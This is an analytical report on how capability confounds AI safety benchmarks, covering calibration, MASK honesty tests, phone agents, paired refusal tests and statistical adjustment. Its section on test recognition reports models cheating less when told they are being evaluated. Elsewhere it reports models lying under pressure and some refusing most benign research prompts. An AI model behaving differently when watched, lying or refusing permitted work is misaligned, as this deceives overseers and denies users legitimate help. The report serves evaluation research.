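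The score also depends on how closely the training resembles the test. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports that adding a new set of safety examples to the older training mix improved a model's result on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, by 85.1% relative to the older mix alone. Training only on plain harmful requests gave the best results on plain requests but helped only slightly against disguised ones. A developer could work hard on disguised requests and barely improve its score on a benchmark of plain ones.

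Training unrelated to safety can also change a safety score. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared models built on the same base but with different later training. After one model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. Deniz and colleagues conclude that alignment strategy matters more than size above about 4 billion parameters. But this training was meant to improve reasoning, so the fall is weak evidence about safety effort. The robustness score also came from AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, the altered reading tasks whose scores tracked capability in the 2024 study, so the model may have become worse at those tasks rather than less safe.

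Finally, developers can do safety work before there is a base model to hold fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's initial training data to make its later behaviour safer, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The developer would get no credit for this work in an experiment that starts from the finished base model, or in a comparison of the model before and after post-training, even if the company released both versions.

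## Tests designed to measure safety separately from ability

Most people who compare developers can't retrain the models, but they can choose what a test measures. They can score only how a model behaved given what it knew or managed to do, and not whether its answer was correct or the task succeeded. A stronger model should then have no automatic advantage. Researchers have applied this idea to calibration, honesty, phone agents and refusals, with more success in some cases than in others.

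### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Poor calibration is a safety problem because users may rely on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

The Brier score is a common measure. Each answer has an outcome of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

so lower scores are better. To see what this measures, take all the answers that a model gave with the same confidence, c, and call the share of them that were right a. Each right answer contributes (1 − c)² and each wrong one c², so the average for the group is

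a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (c − a)² is the calibration error, which is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The other term, a(1 − a), is called refinement. It depends only on how many answers in the group were right, and above 50% accuracy it shrinks as the model gets more of them right. Here are two invented models, each of which has the same confidence in all its answers:

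| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Q | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Q is badly overconfident, since it is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. It still has the better Brier score, less than half of P's, because it answers more questions correctly. Root mean squared calibration error is the square root of the average of the (c − a)² terms alone, so it leaves out refinement. It is 0 for P and 0.09 for Q, so P scores better.

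The choice of measure also makes a large difference with real models. Among the chat models in the 2024 safetywashing study, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with root mean squared calibration error, with both measures scored so that higher means better calibration. With only 26 models, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from about −20% to 55%, but even 55% is far below 95.5%.

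A test that leaves out refinement doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. P has no calibration error, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so a user can't tell which 40% of the answers are wrong. A model that could distinguish its guesses from what it knows would be more useful, and its Brier score would reflect that. But making that distinction takes ability, so a test that excludes ability has to leave it out.

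### Honesty under pressure

Tests of truthfulness have a similar problem, because a model that knows more facts will state fewer falsehoods. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it states otherwise. Several of these researchers had also worked on the 2024 study.

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a fact that researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Researchers first establish what the model "believes", meaning the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. In the version described in Scale Labs' *MASK*, they ask a direct question three times, such as whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions to check whether the replies fit. If the model contradicts itself, they count it as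 having no belief on the matter.

The model then receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement or grant proposal that would read better with a false figure. The prompts don't claim that new evidence has appeared, because that could change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to contradict that belief.

Finally, another AI model works out which position each reply takes on the fact, and a program compares the positions. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, it counts as a lie. A model that gets the poverty rate wrong and repeats its mistake under pressure therefore still counts as honest. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the belief with the truth.

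The automatic labels are reasonably reliable. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether it had just lied, and its answers matched the automatic labels 83.6% of the time.

They tested 30 models. Among the ten in their main comparison, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. For 27 models from five families, they also calculated rank correlations with training compute:

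| Score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 87.3% |
| Honesty (share of examples without a lie) | −59.9% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and fine-tuning, not just from capabilities gained in initial training. The test clearly stops knowledge from raising the honesty score. But the correlation of −59.9% is much stronger than chance would usually produce with 27 models, so a ranking of developers by MASK score would still be confounded and would disadvantage developers with larger models.

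### The objection about evasive answers

Part of this negative correlation may come from how MASK scores answers that are neither honest nor lies. A model counts as not lying if it avoids taking a position under pressure or has no consistent belief to contradict. Scale Labs acknowledges that this raises the honesty score of models whose beliefs are unclear. Smaller models fail the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers count as not lying for this reason.

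One reader of the results suggested leaving such cases out, and dividing the number of honest answers by the number of honest answers and lies together. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | MASK's score | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 25 | 45 | 75% | 55% |
| Large | 45 | 35 | 20 | 65% | 56% |

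The small model leads by ten points on MASK's score, but the two are practically level once the "neither" column is gone. When the reader recalculated the published results in this way, the correlation between accuracy and honesty weakened from −0.72 to −0.57. (These are correlations on the raw scores, and with accuracy instead of compute.)

The researchers replied that they had tried something similar, dropping the cases without a belief but keeping the evasions, and had found much the same overall result. They had not made it their main measure because it would drop different examples for each model, which might make comparisons unfair. They also thought that a model that always evades should count as never lying, though they accepted that some evasions mislead people by omission. They were confident that scale doesn't make models more honest, but not that it makes them less honest, which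 is about as much as the data can support.

Developers' choices could explain more of the variation in later scores. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scored 55.9%, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 44.5%. Scale Labs puts the share of evasive and no-belief answers at roughly 25% to 35% across models. A ten-point difference in that share couldn't by itself produce the gap of nearly forty points between Claude and Gemini.

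But scores also depend on a model's settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% normally and 82.1% with extended reasoning, although its developer's safety effort was the same in both cases. A high score may also have taken little effort to get. When Ren and colleagues added a two-sentence instruction asking for honest and truthful answers, honesty rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and 8.8% for Llama-2-13B.

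### Phone agents

The phone-agent test described at the start of the report separates unsafe choices from failures to do anything relevant. The same results can produce three different safety scores, depending on how the failures are treated. The figures below are from Tang and colleagues, except for the column for moments without an unsafe action, which is 100 minus their unsafe rate.

| Agent | Ordinary phone tasks | No unsafe action | Safe action, of all moments | Safe action, of relevant actions |
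|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 89.6% | 62.0% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 92.1% | 57.9% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 65.2% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 75.4% | 37.3% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 17.4% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 58.5% | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 90.5% | 19.0% | 66.7% |

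When the score counts only harmlessness, AutoGLM ranks second, ahead of Gemini and Seed. It drops to fourth when the score covers only relevant actions. Claude leads on both measures but falls to third on the share of all moments with a safe action, because it fails to act more often than Gemini and Seed. That share counts every failure to act as unsafe, so it favours more skilful agents.

Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices, because skill at ordinary tasks correlated much more strongly with taking any relevant action (0.906) than with choosing safely among such actions (0.239). But this contrast depends almost entirely on one agent, AutoGLM. Without it, the correlations in the table are 0.79 and 0.71. Among the other seven agents, the more skilful tended to choose more safely, perhaps because three of the large general-purpose models were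 both the most skilful and the most carefully trained. Even with all eight agents, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.239 correlation is about −0.56 to 0.81.

Comparisons between individual pairs of agents are more persuasive. Claude and MobileAgent have almost the same skill at ordinary tasks, but 88.0% of Claude's relevant actions were safe, compared with 31.4% of MobileAgent's. The skill comparison slightly favors Claude, because Tang and colleagues allowed its clicks on the ordinary tasks to land further from the target to correct for a systematic offset. Even so, skill could explain a gap that large only if a small difference in skill had a very large effect on safety.

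### Paired refusals

A model can improve its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind. Paired tests prevent this by matching harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects and giving points for answering the harmless ones.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, works this way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines four public tests with a new one, which tries common tricks for getting round refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. The score is a weighted average of two rates:

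score = w × (harmful requests refused) + (1 − w) × (harmless requests answered)

with the greater weight on refusals. If w were two-thirds, say, a model that refused everything would score 67%, while one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93%. The index counts refusals, so a model gets no credit for trying to help with something harmful and making a mess of it, as it can on AgentHarm.

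*RefusalBench*, a test of biological research prompts, shows how much the harmless half can reveal. Nine models each refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, so they look almost identical on that half. But Grok 4.20 refused only 3% of the benign prompts and Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. *RefusalBench* combines the halves with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = (dangerous prompts refused) − (benign prompts refused)

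J is the percentage of dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the percentage of safe prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. If Grok and Kimi both refused every dangerous prompt, Grok would have a J of 97 points and Kimi 9. On a weighted average that gives two-thirds of the weight to refusing dangerous prompts and one-third to answering safe ones, they would score 99% and 70%.

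Paired tests control for blanket caution better than they control for ability, because a model needs understanding to tell a dangerous request from a harmless lookalike. If two developers are equally careful, the one with the stronger model may well get the better paired score. This matters most when the pairs are subtle. When they are easy, most models get nearly everything right and the test stops separating them. XSTest, an older paired test, has 450 prompts, some of which merely sound dangerous, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page now marks it as saturated. Artificial Analysis charts both the index and the refusal rate against its own measure of general capability, so readers can look for a link with ability.

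The index also tests different things for different developers. Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their developers' own services but runs open models on its own machines, without separate safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what a malicious user would face. But a closed model may get part of its score from a filter around it, so the index compares the available protections and is weaker evidence of how the models were trained.

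### Conditional rates cover different items

If a test scores only relevant actions, or only clear answers, a model can't earn a better safety score by being incompetent. However, each model is then scored on a different mix of items, which can reverse a ranking.

Suppose two agents have identical judgment. Each chooses safely 90% of the time at easy moments and 50% of the time at hard ones, and the test has 100 moments of each kind. The stronger agent manages a relevant action every time, so it chooses safely in 140 of 200 cases, or 70%. The weaker one manages a relevant action at only 80 easy moments and 10 hard ones, so it chooses safely in 77 of 90 cases, or 86%. The weaker agent looks safer only because its score leaves out most of the hard moments.

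In the phone study, agents' safety rates can depend heavily on which moments are tested. Tang and colleagues picked out 102 moments at which the safe and unsafe actions were both taps, on well-separated parts of the screen. At these moments, 80.0% of MobileAgent's relevant actions were safe, compared with 31.4% in the full test. GELab-Zero's rate rose from 20.2% to 65.0%, while Gemini's hardly changed. MobileAgent and GELab-Zero did badly overall largely because they followed harmful instructions. They and MAI-UI each took the safe action at no more than 5.2% of the moments that called for a refusal. Those moments make up 28% of the test but account for roughly 40% of the three agents' relevant actions, because carrying on with a task is easier than finding the right button.

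One remedy is to compare two agents only at moments where both took a relevant action. This is fair to both, but it discards most of the test when one agent is like AutoGLM, which took a relevant action at 28.5% of moments, and the moments that remain are probably easier. Tang and colleagues also report each kind of moment separately, which keeps more of the data. This doesn't produce a single ranking, but that may not be a drawback.

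### Recognising the test

Even when a benchmark's design stops models from earning points through knowledge or skill at the task, capability can still affect the score if stronger models more often recognise that they are being tested. MASK avoids stock names such as "John Doe" and obviously fictional settings to try to make its tests harder to recognise.

Training for capability does seem to encourage models to recognize tests. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about their own situation, including whether they were being evaluated, as capabilities training went on. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding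 to Neo Research and lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. A safety comparison of Chinese and American developers could therefore change over those months even if neither group changed its safety work.

Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. During behavioural audits, the company examines its models' internal activity and has a judge rate whether recognition of a test shaped a real choice. It did in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. But as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

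A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
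| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 looks 23 points better than its predecessor without the line that labels the task a test, and 46 points better with it. Half of the apparent 46-point improvement would therefore come from the newer model's response to the label. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Being told about a test is also different from noticing one, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

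Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence, say, might push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work.

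These results make the bias hard to correct. A developer's score could rise because its model became better at guessing what testers want, or fall because the model guessed wrongly. Knowing how often a model recognises tests isn't enough to tell which happened. Finding out would require experiments like Hsu and Arnesen's on every model in a comparison.

*How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) describes how the company now supplements fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that search for bad behaviour. OpenAI also builds simulations from real conversations, and reports that this realistic context seems to make models considerably less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Outsiders would struggle to compare developers this way, because each company holds the records of how people use its own models.

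## Statistical methods for adjusting a safety score for capability

Few safety benchmarks are designed to exclude capability, so most of the scores available for comparing developers partly reflect it. People who compare developers can estimate how much of a score capability accounts for and subtract that amount. Researchers in image recognition did this years before anyone tried it on chatbots, and they ran into several of the same problems.

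### Two precedents from image recognition

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and spoiled them in 15 ways, such as blur, snow and pixelation, at five levels of severity. They used AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, as a baseline. For each kind of damage,

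corruption error = (network's error rates on spoiled pictures) / (AlexNet's error rates on the same pictures)

with the error rates summed over the five severities. But a network that is better at recognising clean pictures will usually be better with spoiled ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much worse each network became:

relative corruption error = (rise in the network's error rate from clean to spoiled pictures) / (rise in AlexNet's error rate)

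The table gives both measures as percentages, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage. Lower is better.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, corruption error fell by nearly a quarter, but relative corruption error rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed. The last column still shows real differences between models. For example, DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but loses less accuracy when the images are corrupted.

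With plain subtraction, however, a network that guesses at random would count as perfectly robust. It does equally badly on clean and corrupted images, so its relative corruption error is zero.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, instead estimated from data how much accuracy normally carries over. They tested 204 ImageNet models on the standard pictures and on "shifted" ones, such as photographs that other researchers had collected afresh. They then fitted a line to the 78 models with no special robustness training, and defined

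effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy that the line predicts from the standard test

Taori and colleagues call standard accuracy a confounder in comparisons of models' robustness. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a test with shifted pictures, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. Suppose that ordinary models with standard scores of 80% and 90% usually get 69% and 81% on the shifted pictures. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's shifted score and the usual one for its standard score, so the two models have +6 and −5.

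Taori and colleagues fitted their line on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with log(p / (1 − p)). This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 95% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. It also keeps the line from predicting an accuracy above 100%. Accuracy on the standard test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on one newly collected test set. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no improvement beyond that prediction.

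### Why these measures lost ground

In a 2024 study that was Hendrycks's idea, Ren and colleagues complained that later researchers dropped measures such as effective robustness. They cite the 2021 paper on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from captioned pictures. That paper did report effective robustness, so researchers may not have dropped these measures as completely as the study suggests. CLIP also exposed a weakness in effective robustness.

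*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributed CLIP's unusually high effective robustness to the content of its training data and ruled out the amount. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, then found that much of the advantage came from the choice of reference test. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when they predicted accuracy under distribution shift from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when they predicted it from YFCC accuracy.

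A model does worse on a reference test that is unlike its training data, so the line predicts a lower score for it on the shifted test, which the model then beats. Shi and colleagues corrected for this by predicting from both reference tests at once, using a plane instead of a line. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, beat the single-test prediction by 5.96 points on average, but their average advantage fell to zero when both reference tests were used.

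A capabilities score made up of exam questions could have the same problem. If a developer trains its models mainly to write software, the score will understate their ability. On a safety test where stronger models do better, their predicted safety scores will then be too low, and the developer will look unusually careful. Shi and colleagues' remedy requires knowing what every model learned from, and they acknowledge that it doesn't apply directly to models with private training data, which include most of the leading chatbots.

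The line also depends on which models are in the panel. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and Lin (2022) found real cases where models with better standard accuracy did worse on shifted data. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because of how researchers chose the models.

### Subtracting a trend line

To adjust a safety score in the same way, fit a line to the panel,

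predicted safety score = a + b × capability

and take each model's residual, its distance above or below the line:

capability-adjusted score = actual safety score − predicted safety score

In this invented example, two developers have one model each. Developer A's model has a capability of 80 and developer B's has 50. The trend in safety scores is 40 + 0.5 × capability on test 1 and 90 − 0.4 × capability on test 2.

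| Test | Developer | Predicted score | Actual score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 84 | +4 |
| 1 | B | 65 | 73 | +8 |
| 2 | A | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| 2 | B | 70 | 66 | −4 |

A leads by 11 points on test 1, but a model that much stronger than B's would normally lead by 15, so the adjustment puts B ahead by 4. On test 2, where weaker models tend to score higher, B leads by 4 but would be expected to lead by 12, so the adjustment puts A ahead by 8.

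These reversals depend on the slope, b:

adjusted gap = raw gap − b × capability gap

On test 1, A and B would tie if the slope b were 11/30, or about 0.37. With a slope of 0.3, A would keep a lead of 2 points. A typical panel is not enough to determine which slope is right. Suppose 25 models have capabilities with a standard deviation of 15, and their safety scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 8. The 95% confidence interval for a slope of 0.5 then runs from about 0.28 to 0.72, which includes slopes that put A ahead and slopes that put B ahead. Even if 0.5 is exactly right, B's adjusted lead of 4 points is weak evidence, because with that much scatter the adjusted scores of two models picked at random would differ by more than 4 points about 70% of the time.

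### Matching, partial correlation and multilevel models

Matching means comparing each model only with rivals of nearly equal capability, so it doesn't require fitting a line. A's model, for example, might be compared with those between 75 and 85 in capability. A 5-point difference in capability would still correspond to 2.5 points on test 1, so the band should be narrow, but a narrow band may contain hardly any models. The closest match may also come from a different year, when developers were using different safety methods. B has no model near A's in capability, so matching can't be used to compare the two, which is reasonable given how far apart they are.

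A partial rank correlation measures whether two things are still related among models of equal capability. Wang and colleagues calculated it by ranking their models on two scores and on capability, using capability ranks to predict the ranks on each score, and then correlating the two sets of residuals. For ordinary correlations, the same idea gives a formula:

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc × r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²) × (1 − r_yc²))

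If two safety tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.6 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²) = 0.11/0.51, or about 0.22, so most of their apparent agreement came from capability.

Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks among 19 models. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the result mainly confirms that two measures of similar behaviour agree. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled whole developers instead of single models. A partial correlation describes a whole panel of models and doesn't rank developers. It could help show whether safety effort improves scores, but only if someone had measured that effort.

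To rate developers directly, analysts can use a multilevel model, which divides the residual in two:

safety score = a + b × capability + developer term + model term

All of a developer's models share its developer term, and the model term covers whatever is peculiar to one model. A single good result may be a fluke, so the method pulls each developer's average residual towards zero, and pulls harder when the developer has few models:

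estimated developer term = average residual × n × D / (n × D + M)

where n is the developer's number of models, D is the variance between developers and M is the variance between models from the same developer. Suppose the standard deviations are 4 and 8, so D is 16 and M is 64. B's +8 on test 1 comes from a single model, and it shrinks to 8 × 16/80 = 1.6. If A's +4 were instead the average of ten models, it would shrink only to 4 × 160/224 = 2.9, and A would move ahead of B.

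The method also gives probabilities. In this example, assuming normal distributions, A has a 91% chance of being better than the average developer and B has a 67% chance. The chance that A is better than B is only about 62%, which a ranking wouldn't show. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* (1997) recommended multilevel models for rating hospitals and doctors partly because such models can give probabilities of this kind.

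### The comparison with hospitals

A hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths, however good its care. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, therefore adjusts hospitals' results for how ill their patients are. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues advised Medicare on the methods in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (2012). The Institute of Mathematical Statistics describes the aim as comparing each hospital's results with those expected if the same patients had received care matching the national norm.

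Hospitals with few patients raise the same problem as developers with few models. Glance, Li and Dick (2016), in *Quality of Quality Measurement*, simulated hospitals of known quality and tested how well different methods identified the low-quality ones. According to the trade publication OR Manager (2016), multilevel models missed 90.6% of low-quality hospitals at low volumes, compared with 65.3% for models without shrinkage. But only 5.3% of the hospitals that the multilevel models labelled low-quality were actually average, compared with 38.9% for models without shrinkage.

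Shrinkage is also biased if small providers differ from the rest. Hospitals with few patients tend to have worse results, so pulling them towards the overall average makes them look better than they are. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) notes that Medicare's model for heart attacks greatly underestimated death rates at such hospitals. A new AI developer with one model could get an average rating for the same reason.

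One important difference is that patients are usually ill before they reach the hospital, whereas a developer builds the model whose capability the analyst adjusts for.

### When capability depends on safety choices

Statisticians call a variable a "bad control" if adjusting for it moves an estimate away from the effect they want to measure. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the traditional rule of thumb of not adjusting for anything the treatment affects. Here the treatment is safety effort. Experiments on reasoning models showed that safety training can make a model less capable, so adjusting for capability breaks the rule.

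Suppose that safety training directly adds 10 points to a model's score and lowers its capability by 8, and that the trends in the worked example reflect the true effect of capability. On test 1, the lost capability lowers the score by 4 points, so the training raises the score by 6 overall. On test 2, the lost capability raises the score by 3.2 points, so the training raises the score by 13.2 overall. An analyst who compares models of equal capability will find a gain of 10 points on both tests.

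Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, distinguish the total effect (6 or 13.2 here) from the direct effect (10). Adjusting for capability hides part of the total effect, but that may not matter. Someone who wants to know how much the training improved the score needs the total effect, but may prefer the direct effect for judging how much safety work a developer did, regardless of how the model's capability changed.

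Even the estimate of the direct effect will be wrong if something unmeasured affects both capability and the safety score. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about smoking. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, the pattern reverses. When a non-smoker's baby is small, there must be another cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Comparing only low-weight babies therefore makes smoking look less harmful than it is.

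Comparing only models of equal capability can mislead in the same way. Suppose one developer's safety training reduced its model's capability, and a rival did no safety training. If the two models are equally capable, the first developer probably had better engineers or data to make up for the loss. Better engineers may also produce safer models, in which case the adjusted comparison would wrongly attribute their effect to safety training. If safety training had instead raised capability, the comparison would understate its effect on safety. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) warns that adjusting for an intermediate variable can remove part of an effect and introduce this kind of false association.

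Leaving capability out doesn't solve the problem, because capability is a confound. The case that Cinelli and colleagues call "Damned if you do, damned if you don't" fits AI developers well, even if safety training has no effect on capability. Money pays for both capability and safety effort, and good engineering improves both capability and the safety score. An analyst who doesn't adjust for capability will mistake its benefits for benefits of safety effort, but adjusting for it creates a false association between money and engineering. The analyst can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth without further assumptions. Cinelli and colleagues suggest assuming plausible limits for the unmeasured effects and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

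In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, the economists Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) look for a better option than including or dropping a bad control. They studied how much people's earnings fall when they lose their jobs. Occupation affects earnings, but losing a job can also change a person's occupation. They show that in some conditions, adjusting for the control's value before the treatment, here the person's old occupation, is enough. Their methods gave estimates of lost earnings roughly 30% smaller than either including current occupation or ignoring it.

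For AI models, the nearest equivalents are the base model's capability before post-training and the amount of training compute. Developers often don't release their base models, and some do safety work during initial training, so even a base model's capability may partly reflect safety choices. Compute is less affected by those choices, but it still reflects a developer's wealth. Caetano and colleagues also rely on earnings from before and after the job loss, whereas a table of scores for released models contains only the equivalent of the later earnings.

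To tell whether capability is a confounder or a step between cause and effect, analysts need to know how developers trained the models. More scores from the same models can't show which it is. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out that the correlations can be the same in both cases and that the same statistical test applies to both.

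### Errors in the capability measure and the line

Random error in the capabilities score makes the fitted line too flat. If 70% of the variance in measured capability is real and the rest is noise, a true slope of 0.5 will be estimated as about 0.35. Suppose A's model really is 30 points more capable than B's. The adjustment then takes 10.5 points off A's lead on test 1 when it should take off 15, and A finishes half a point ahead instead of 4 points behind.

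A bigger panel can make this problem worse. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) examines claims in social science that one trait predicts an outcome even after controlling for another. Such claims are often spurious when the measures are imperfect, and the false positive rate approached 100% in some of the situations studied. The rate was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures. A large sample reduces random uncertainty but does not remove the uncorrected part of the confound, so the spurious effect looks more certain. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend methods that include measurement error in the model.

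The capabilities score may also leave out relevant abilities. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge but not planning or tool use. A model that is a better agent than those scores suggest will still have an unfair advantage or disadvantage on an agent safety test.

The trend line also reflects safety work, because nearly all the developers whose models were used to fit it did some. An adjusted score of zero therefore means an average result, not an absence of effort. If every developer doubled its effort and all the scores rose by the same amount, the adjusted scores wouldn't change.

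If developers of stronger models also do more safety work, that extra work makes the line steeper. Suppose that on test 1 each point of capability raises the safety score by only 0.3 points, and the other 0.2 in the slope comes from the extra safety work. Subtracting 0.5 per point then removes credit that A earned through that work. With a slope of 0.3, A would be 2 points ahead of B. Taori and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their line only to models without special robustness training. Leading chatbots have all had safety training, so they include no comparable group, and base models behave too differently to serve as one.

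### The strongest models and the highest scores

The developers that people most want to compare often have the strongest models, and there may be no similar models to compare them with. The analyst then has to extend the fitted line beyond the capability range of the rest of the panel. The usual margin of error barely reflects the risk of doing this, because it assumes the line stays straight. For a panel of 20 models with an average capability of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the margin for a new model at 80 is only about a fifth wider than for one at 50.

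Taori and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 network had got wrong, did not follow a single straight line when plotted against standard accuracy. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while the scores of stronger networks rose steeply with standard accuracy. Anyone who had fitted a line to the weaker networks would have predicted a near-chance score for the next strong one and mistaken its actual score for a breakthrough in robustness. Safety benchmarks could produce similar bends if their designers keep only the items that current models fail.

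Adjustment is also misleading when models reach the maximum score. If two models both score 100 on test 1, one with a capability of 50 gets an adjusted score of +35 and one with a capability of 80 gets +20. Neither model could have scored higher, so the weaker one looks better only because the line predicted a lower score for it. When Wang and colleagues tried a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request. Averaging over three prompts left no model at the maximum, and the partial correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72. A harder test is a better solution here than a more elaborate adjustment.

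### The absolute-risk objection

Suppose test 2 measures the percentage of attacks that a model resists. A's model resists 62% and B's resists 66%, yet A has the better adjusted score, partly because models as strong as A's usually resist only 58%. That comparison doesn't help someone harmed by a successful attack on A's model. The public has reason to care about how often harm happens, and an allowance for capability can look like an excuse. A also chose to build a stronger model, so if strength brings risk, A accepted that risk deliberately, but the adjustment treats it as outside A's control.

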